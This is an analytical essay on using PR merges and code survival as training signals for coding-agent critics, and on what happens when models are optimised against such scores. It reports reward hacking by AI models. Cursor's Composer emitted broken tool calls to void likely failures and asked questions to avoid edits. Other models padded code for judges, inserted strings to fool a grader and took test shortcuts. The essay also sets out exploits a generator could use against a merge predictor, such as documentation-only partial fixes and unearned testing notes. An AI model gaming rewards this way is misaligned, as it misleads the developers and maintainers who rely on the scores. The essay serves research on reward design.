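Wang and colleagues checked whether the rubrics predict success. The table gives the percentage-point difference in success rate between segments with and without each behaviour. In SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, a similar collection of coding tasks, success means passing the tests.

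| Behaviour | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real-world outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Added unrequested features | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| User asked to remove or revert the work | no user | no user | −13 |

Incomplete work strongly predicts failed tests but has almost no relation to the real-world outcome. Repeating a failed action and adding unrequested features are associated with slightly better outcomes, and these differences are statistically significant.

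When a user keeps working with an agent until the PR is good, the merge label marks the earlier bad segments as successes too. Long sessions may also involve more valuable tasks that people are determined to finish. Getting stuck can therefore be associated with merges even if users don't like it. Whatever the reason, a success score trained only on merge labels has little basis for penalising incomplete code.

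### How well the critics predict outcomes

The table shows every version of the critic. Each AUC is for the outcome that version learned to predict, and the last column is the share of SWE-bench tasks solved when the critic picks one of eight attempts. All versions trained on 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts with test results, and the first had no other data.

| Training labels | Real-world AUC | Tasks solved, best of 8 |
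|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival of all lines | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival of all lines, and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival of at least half, and rubrics | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Surviving fraction, and rubrics | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better training signal, citing AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges. OpenHands repeats this comparison in its summary without mentioning the 0.64. But these scores come from different tests, since the merge critics predict merges on 1,547 segments and the survival critics predict survival on 1,083. Survival may be easier to predict from the record of a session, because a confused agent's code is likely to be rewritten whether or not the PR is merged. Without rubrics,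 the two AUCs are almost equal at 0.64 and 0.65. With rubrics, only one of the three survival versions does better than the merge critic.

The differences may also be due to chance. If the 1,547 segments were independent, the margin of error on an AUC near 0.6 would be about 0.03. But they come from only 386 conversations, and segments from one PR share a merge label. If each conversation counts as one observation, the margin is roughly 0.06, as large as the gap between 0.64 and 0.58. Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of dependence can matter a lot. When they treated each line as independent, maintainers appeared to modify the agent Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. Only 3 of those differences remained after they allowed for the similarity of lines within a repository.

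The merge critics' F1 of 0.86 is no better than always answering "merged", which would score the same because about 75% of the test segments belong to merged PRs. The best survival critic scores 0.71, while always predicting survival would score 0.70.

An AUC of 0.64 is therefore fair evidence that the record of an agent's work predicts merges a little better than chance, but it doesn't show that the critic assesses the code itself. The record also contains file paths, project names and the user's way of writing, and Wang and colleagues describe a test set of held-out segments rather than unfamiliar projects or users. Some of the AUC may come from recognising users whose PRs usually get merged.

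### Eight attempts by two models

Wang and colleagues tested selection on 148 tasks from SWE-bench Verified where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, because only on such tasks can the choice of attempt change the result. On all 500 tasks, the gain is smaller, from 73.2% to 77.8% for the best critic.

With merge labels, adding rubrics raises the result from 57.1%, about the same as a random choice, to 72.1%, even though the AUC on merges falls from 0.64 to 0.58. This is another case where the critic that predicts merges better is worse at selection. Once the critic has rubrics, replacing merge labels with survival labels adds only 1.7 points, or two or three tasks.

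However, four of the eight attempts are by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four are by its Claude Opus 4.5. A critic could do well by recognising which model wrote each attempt and preferring attempts by the better model. Several results suggest that this is happening. The next table gives each critic's gain over a random choice, in percentage points.

| Critic | Best of 4 by Sonnet | Best of 4 by Opus | Best of 8 by both |
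|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival of all lines | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival of all lines, and rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

The best critic gains 3.9 or 2.6 points when it chooses among four attempts by one model, and 14.8 points when it chooses among four attempts from the mixed pool. The number of attempts is the same, so most of the difference must come from mixing the models or from differences between the sets of tasks.

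The critic's gain also grows with the number of attempts much as it would if the critic preferred the better model. A rule that always picked an attempt by the better model, if there was one, would achieve 57% of its full gain with two attempts drawn at random from the pool and 97% with four. The critic achieves 56% and 93% of its own. A preference for the weaker model would also explain how the critic trained only on tests can do so much worse than chance. Wang and colleagues could test this by comparing their critic with a rule that always picks Opus.

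A critic that favors the better model's attempts is useful to someone who runs several models at once. In reinforcement learning, all the attempts at a task come from the same model, so this preference can't help rank them. The relevant gains are those within a single model, which were measured on at most 148 tasks, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The outcome-only critic's failure to transfer from Sonnet to Opus and the rubric critic's success on both models are therefore less certain than they look.

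### Stopping early and choosing training data

In the early-stopping test, the agent produces attempts one at a time and the system accepts the first that the critic scores above 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that the best critic gains 17.7 points over random selection with an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than generating all eight. That average is still higher than for random selection, which needs only one attempt.

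The gain is also hard to interpret. The critic trained only on tests gains 12.9 points in the same experiment, although its best-of-8 choices are 12.3 points worse than random. A critic can apparently produce a gain in this experiment without ranking solutions well, so the gain is weak evidence of whether a critic would work as a reward.

The third use is to select data for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways.

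| Training segments | Tasks solved, out of 500 | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | |
| Chosen at random | 231 | −0.4 points |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | +1.2 points |
| All lines survived | 252 | +3.8 points |

Six extra tasks out of 500 could easily be chance. The group selected by observed survival did better, but the comparison has a confounder. Every segment in that group had produced a commit that ended up in a PR, while the random group was drawn from all segments, including many that hadn't produced one. Training on completed work may help whether or not every line survived. A random sample of segments with a survival label would have been a better control.

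### Did the merges or the rubrics help?

On the selection results alone, the rubrics account for most of the critic's improvement. Adding merge labels to the test results raised the critic from 45.6% to 57.1%, which only matched a random choice. Adding rubrics raised it another 15 points.

The rubrics' contribution is less clear. They may have taught the critic to recognise behaviour that causes failures. They also let it train on about 150,000 segments instead of the 8,203 with merge labels, and reading that many sessions might have helped whatever the task. A third possibility is that the critic learned to detect faults from the rubrics and to penalise them from the test results in SWE-Gym, where skipped tests and incomplete code strongly predict failure. SWE-Gym attempts supply about a third of the success labels for the merge critics and half of those for the survival critics. In that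 case merges would have contributed very little.

A critic trained on all the rubrics and the SWE-Gym results, but with no merge or survival labels, would help separate these explanations. If it also reached about 72%, the merge labels would be unnecessary for this purpose. Wang and colleagues don't report such a critic.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tested the rubrics without the trained critic by asking a language model to judge attempts with them. They compared this with other ways of choosing among eight attempts by the same model. In one of these, a method from the AI company Scale, an agent explores the repository and writes a list of criteria for each task, and a judge then scores patches against the list without running tests, as Scale Labs describes it. Yao and colleagues also built a stronger variant, whose criteria take the attempts into account.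 The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two open models.

| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands' rubrics, untrained judge | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Scale's criteria for each task | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Criteria for each task, written after reading the attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |

The fixed rubrics gave no improvement. This suggests that they are mainly useful as training material, and that a list of general faults is too coarse to distinguish between several competent attempts at one task. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the untrained judge had never seen which behaviours lead to success.

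### From a score to a training reward

Wang and colleagues propose their critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but their experiments cover only selection, early stopping and fine-tuning. They warn that relying on the score alone could lead to reward hacking, and recommend using it as one signal among several. The critic reads everything the agent writes during a session, so a generator trained on its score could learn to raise that score by changing its reports as well as its code.

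OpenHands uses the critic in its product. Wang and Smith explain in *The Verification Stack* (2026) that a low score can stop a run or make the agent try again before it pushes any code, though the OpenHands documentation calls the feature "highly experimental". If a low-scoring attempt never reaches a PR, it gets no merge label, so the next critic's training data won't show whether the current critic was right to reject it.

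Other developers have built critics that don't depend on merges. Google's *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* describes a reviewer that examines patches by Jules, Google's coding agent, before submission. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) presents small critics, trained on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, that advise an agent while it works. They improved the results of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6% to 16.0%.

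The closest parallel is *The Verification Horizon*, for which the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model judged from each engineer's reply whether they were satisfied with the assistant's previous response. Each reply concerns the work just before it, which avoids the problem of dividing a PR's label among segments. The signal is still sparse, with 76.6% of the judgements neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

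The team trained the coding model directly on these judgements instead of training a reward model, raising the probability of responses that users liked and lowering the probability of those they disliked. It argues that a reward model would reduce users' varied intentions to a fixed approximation, which a stronger generator would learn to exploit. The coding model solved 59.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. The team didn't train a reward model for comparison, so its objection to one is untested.

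Its results also raise doubts about filtering data by outcome. Removing whole conversations that failed or that users abandoned brought no significant gain. Ignoring only the responses that users disliked lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. A session that ends badly can still contain useful steps, such as finding the right file, and a filter based on merges would discard them.

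Yao and colleagues used rubric scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. They stopped each attempt after 40 steps and scored it against criteria for that task. The trained model solved 51.6% of the evaluation tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on test results and 44.5% for the original model. However, they wrote and tuned the criteria using earlier attempts whose test results they already knew. The experiment is evidence that behavioural rubrics can guide training when test results are used to identify which behaviours matter, but it leaves open whether merges could replace the tests.

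## What happens when a coding model is optimised against the score

A merge predictor's errors do limited harm when it scores changes that people wrote without aiming for a high score. Selecting patches or training a model for high scores makes the errors more harmful, because the highest-scoring patches tend to be ones the predictor overrates. OpenHands did not use its critic in reinforcement learning, so the evidence has to come from theory, other learned rewards, and companies that train on users' reactions.

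### How much of a higher score is quality

Suppose a patch's score is its quality plus an error, $S = Q + E$. Both parts are independent, follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and average 0. The expected quality of a patch with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\; s$$

If the error has three times the variance of quality, the fraction is 1/4. A patch that scores 4 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, so the predictor overrates it by 3. This predictor would still rank the better of two random patches higher two-thirds of the time. It is also safe in the sense that choosing higher-scoring patches always raises expected quality, though slowly.

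The fraction depends on the generator as well as the predictor, and the same predictor becomes less useful as the generator improves. If training halves the variance of quality by removing the worst patches, and the predictor's errors stay the same, the fraction falls from 1/4 to 1/7.

Selecting the top-scoring patch can seriously reduce quality when the predictor's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. As a rough illustration, suppose a second predictor is exact except that it adds 10 points to one patch in 1,000, regardless of quality. The table gives the expected quality of the top-scoring patch, in standard deviations above the average.

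| Candidates | Normal errors, three times the variance of quality | Exact, except for the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

With 1,000 candidates, at least one patch will probably trigger the fault and get the highest score, so the second predictor goes from much better than the first to slightly worse. A test on 300 past changes would probably contain no example of the fault.

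In this example the error is never larger than 10. Under a heavy-tailed distribution there are always rarer faults with even larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a generator can then reach an arbitrarily high reward while its output is no more useful than before training. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

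A merge probability can't exceed 1, so its error is bounded. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a developer who uses them as the reward should probably cap them. Even with a cap, a bad patch can still get a merge probability of 0.99.

### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for language models that follow general instructions. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

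They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the optimised and the original model assign to the optimised model's answers. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are separate constants for each method. Best-of-n selection peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is no better than the original model at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 for 4 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000, the most that the team tried. Choosing among four patches is therefore a very mild form of optimisation.

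Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't make the gold score decline, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind. More training data and larger proxies gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The constants are specific to those models and tasks, so they aren't a sound basis for predicting where the gold score would peak when a model is optimised against a merge predictor.

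Leaving out the reward model does not fully avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences. The Qwen Team's direct training on users' reactions could have a similar problem, because the set of reactions was fixed.

### Learned judges of code and agents

More recent experiments, some of them with code, show the same pattern. In one, described in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train models to write web pages. The reward came from static judges, which are language models that score the source code, screenshots or both. The models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer styling and script code. The team then built a judge that operates each page in a browser before scoring it, so that the reward depended on what the page did. With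 this judge, output length stayed stable and results on test tasks were better.

In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, an agent trained against a language-model judge inserted increasingly complex code-like strings into its answers until the judge wrongly passed them. Adding a style check fixed this.

Most such reports infer the damage from later tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures it directly, on a task where an exact program can check every answer and the reasons the model gives for it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained against deliberately lenient checkers while the exact program scored the same outputs. In every repeated run with one of these checkers, the model ended with a lower true reward than a model trained against the exact program, and the difference was significant in most runs. The hacked model padded its answers, but the padding wasn't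 visible in its overall F1. The task isn't code generation, but merge predictors are often too lenient as well.

### Training on live acceptance

Users' live reactions are the closest signal to a merge that a company can collect in bulk. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses them to train its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and reported by the company itself, but they are evidence that training on acceptance can improve a coding model.

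Composer also learned two ways around the reward. At first, training discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to produce broken calls so that the failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating the broken calls as negative examples. A merge reward that ignores undecided PRs would have a similar loophole.

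The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward never favoured stopping, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users object when they don't get what they need. Their objections help catch faults that they notice within an hour or so, but are less help with an edit that looks fine and breaks something a month later.

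According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft instead used a language model to grade the suggestions that Copilot shows as a developer types. The team used these grades during training and used live acceptance only to compare finished versions. This separation seems wise, because dismissals per user fell by 22.4% when the team stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, without changing the model. A reward based on dismissals would have credited the model for that interface change.

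A later version of the model and editor lowered dismissals by another 10.1%, but the estimated changes in accepted and retained characters were negative. None of these differences was significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Fewer dismissals don't necessarily mean more useful suggestions, and a measure not used in training is a better check on the training measure.

### What a generator could exploit in a merge predictor

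None of the merge-predictor studies described so far included training a code generator against the predictor. Every exploit of a merge predictor is therefore inferred, although some have close parallels in the experiments above.

| Behaviour | Closest demonstration | Against a merge predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Longer output | Longer web code for static judges; padded answers for lenient checkers | Inferred |
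| Titles and descriptions of a favoured length | None | Inferred from feature importances |
| Familiar style | None | Inferred from insiders' higher merge rates |
| Avoiding contested changes | Composer's clarifying questions | Inferred |
| Smaller changes | None | Inferred, probably weak |

Titles and descriptions are the easiest target, because a generator can change them without touching the code. Their lengths were among the strongest features in Pansuriya and colleagues' forest, though whether longer or shorter text scores higher depends on the dataset. With a tree-based predictor, extra length stops raising the score after the last threshold, because all longer descriptions fall into the same branch. With a neural network, the score could keep rising even for text far outside the training range.

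A generator can also imitate the style of people whose patches get merged, as with the insiders' helper function. Copying passages from elsewhere in the project would make a patch look even more familiar, but maintainers don't want that. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names duplicated functionality as one reason maintainers reject agents' PRs.

Avoiding contested changes is perhaps the most worrying possibility, because each patch would look reasonable by itself. In training, the generator is assigned an issue, but it can solve only part of it. For the CSV bug, it could leave the CSV reader unchanged and add a sentence to the documentation saying that files must end with a newline. The last row would still go missing, but the existing tests would pass, the diff would be one line long, and few reviewers object to documentation.

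A coding model has less to gain from changing patch size alone, since size made little difference to merge rates in Fan and colleagues' Eclipse data. The easiest way to make patch A smaller would be to leave out its test.

### The next training set

PRs submitted by agents trained on predicted merges become training data for the next predictor. Suppose half of a project's 1,000 human PRs include a note on how the author tested the change. Maintainers merged 80% of the PRs with a note and 60% of those without, because people who write such notes have usually done the testing. An agent trained on the predictor's score adds a note to every PR, whether or not it tested the change. Maintainers merge half of the 1,000 PRs it submits.

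| | With a note | Without a note |
|---|---|---|
| Human PRs | 400 of 500 merged | 300 of 500 merged |
| Agent PRs | 500 of 1,000 merged | none |
| Next training set | 900 of 1,500 merged (60%) | 300 of 500 merged (60%) |

After retraining, the predictor no longer scores a PR higher for including the note. This closes the exploit, but it also removes a signal that was still valid for human authors, and the next generator can exploit another feature. Recording which PRs came from agents would allow the note to be weighted differently for agents and humans, provided the record is accurate.

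The loop can also reinforce the predictor's errors. If maintainers use the predictor to decide what to read first, overrated PRs get prompt attention while underrated ones go stale and are closed. The labels then agree with the score partly because the score influenced them. Patches that a critic blocks before submission get no label, so a developer could pay reviewers to label a small random sample of them.

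Reviewers would probably adapt too. If every agent PR has a polished note on testing, they may stop trusting such notes or start asking for the test output. No experiment has followed reviewers through several rounds of this kind of training, but their habits can change quickly, as they did in the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied. A predictor trained on agent PRs from mid-2025 would have learned from a much less careful process than the one used by early 2026.

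### How well the safeguards hold

Masud and colleagues advise requiring code to pass tests before the learned score counts. Their survey cites Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting code runs correctly. Patch C and the note in the documentation would still get through.

Generators also exploit the tests. The Qwen Team trained a model with test-based rewards and checked its attempts for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. On SWE-bench Verified, the model passed the tests in 77.8% of attempts, but more than half of those passes involved a shortcut. The team then trained a model with a monitor that penalised shortcuts, and added newly discovered ones to the monitor's list between rounds. The pass rate fell to 65.7%, but the rate of passes without a detected shortcut rose from 36.5% to 65.0%. *The Verification Horizon* presents this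 as evidence that a reward has to develop along with the generator. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so passes with shortcuts it couldn't detect count as clean.

Even when the merge score is used only to break ties, it may strongly affect training. Suppose a passing patch earns 1 plus 0.01 times its merge score, and all four patches in a group pass. Their merge scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so their rewards differ by at most 0.002. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, exactly as they would be with a weight of 1. As the generator improves, more groups contain only passing patches, so the merge score determines the advantages in more of the training. A developer who wants a weak tie-breaker has to leave out the division or ignore small differences. The problem is milder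 in best-of-n selection, because the score only chooses once among a few passing patches.

Training can discourage the model from drifting from the original by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between them from the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can work when errors in the reward have light tails and can fail when they have heavy tails. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score that the model reached at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

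Some exploits also incur only a small penalty. If the original generator ends one description in 100 with a particular sentence, a generator that always does so but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, which is less than the divergence from choosing the best of 1,000 patches. A penalty strict enough to prevent the sentence might also prevent the generator from learning to write better code.

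An ensemble averages several predictors, which reduces errors that differ between them. Averaging four predictors like the first one above raises the share of a score gain that is real quality from 25% to 57% if their errors are independent, but only to 28% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. High correlation seems likely when all the predictors learn from the same merges, since each would pick up the same preference for insiders' code. Combining a merge predictor with a differently trained judge, such as one that runs the code, should help more. These percentages are calculated, and no experiment has yet tested an ensemble of merge predictors as a reward.

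Fresh judgements from maintainers are the most direct safeguard, because they can show when the score keeps rising but quality doesn't. A few hundred blind comparisons per round would be enough to detect a large decline in quality and stop the training, but probably too few to train a new reward model from scratch, given the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons.

Adding new judgements to the existing training data may work better than replacing it. Shum and colleagues compared three reward models on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash. The one trained on Qwen's own attempts had an AUC of 0.785, and the one trained on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUC of 0.778. The one trained on a mixture reached 0.804 and was also the best calibrated. The differences are small, however, and the labels came from tests.

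### Merge history without a merge predictor

Merged patches can also guide a generator without estimating whether maintainers would accept a new patch. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) rewards a model for reproducing the patch that a project merged. Its training examples are bug fixes with a linked issue, selected from 11 million filtered PRs. The model receives the issue and the full text of the relevant files, some of which need no change, and writes a patch. The reward is −1 if the patch is badly formatted, and otherwise its textual similarity to the merged patch, from 0 to 1. GRPO compares the attempts at each issue.

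The similarity comes from a standard Python function, which computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number in both texts. Suppose patch A is the merged fix and has 500 characters. A copy with one comparison reversed drops the first row of every file, yet scores 0.998. A different, equally valid fix of 500 characters with only 150 matching ones scores 0.30. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage such alternatives.

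Partial credit still helped when the model received the right files and wrote one patch per issue. The model solved 34.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks after training with the graded similarity reward, compared with 29.0% when only an exact copy earned a reward and 29.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model solved 5.4%, mainly because it formatted only 12% of its patches correctly. The headline result of 41.0% depends on generating 500 patches per task and using tests to help choose among them.

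This reward is harder to exploit than a merge score because a long description doesn't raise it, and the highest-scoring patch is one that maintainers accepted. It mostly errs by scoring good alternatives too low and near copies with a serious fault too high. It also needs a merged solution for every training task, so it can't score a patch for an open issue.

Training directly on merged PRs is even simpler. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 16.4 million PRs and removed those that were unmerged, written by bots or didn't change core source files, among other exclusions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the edits in the remaining 2 million. After a second round of training on benchmark-style tasks, it solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the standard instruction-trained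 version. The second round used solutions to 75,000 smaller exercises, so the gain can't be attributed to merged PRs alone.

Imitation gives the generator no score to optimise, and it avoids the unreliable label 0 by ignoring rejected PRs. But it weights all accepted edits equally, including those that maintainers merged without reading, and it provides no way to pick the best of the generator's own patches.

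*Learning to Commit* describes a way to use merge history without changing the model. An agent attempts a past task without access to the solution, then compares its patch with the accepted one and writes down what it missed, such as a naming convention or an internal function it should have used. After 24 of these exercises, it consults its notes when working on new tasks.

Li and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on one company-internal repository. They built the notes in four ways and compared an agent given each version with an agent given no notes. The first column of figures is the overlap between the files the agent changed and those in the accepted patch. The second is how much longer the agent's patch was than the accepted one.

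| Notes built from | File overlap, with / without notes | Extra length, with / without notes |
|---|---|---|
| All past tasks, in sequence | 80% / 61% | 69% / 159% |
| All past tasks, in parallel | 81% / 72% | 80% / 106% |
| Similar tasks, in parallel | 80% / 68% | 62% / 88% |
| Similar tasks, in sequence | 71% / 71% | 122% / 113% |

The agent without notes had an overlap that ranged from 61% to 72% across repeated runs of the same seven tasks. That range is a fair estimate of how much these results vary by chance, so the largest gain, 19 points, looks lucky, and an advantage of about 10 points is more believable. Similarity to the accepted patch also has the same weakness here as in SWE-RL. But the notes are short enough for a maintainer to read and correct, which is hardly possible with a reward model's weights.
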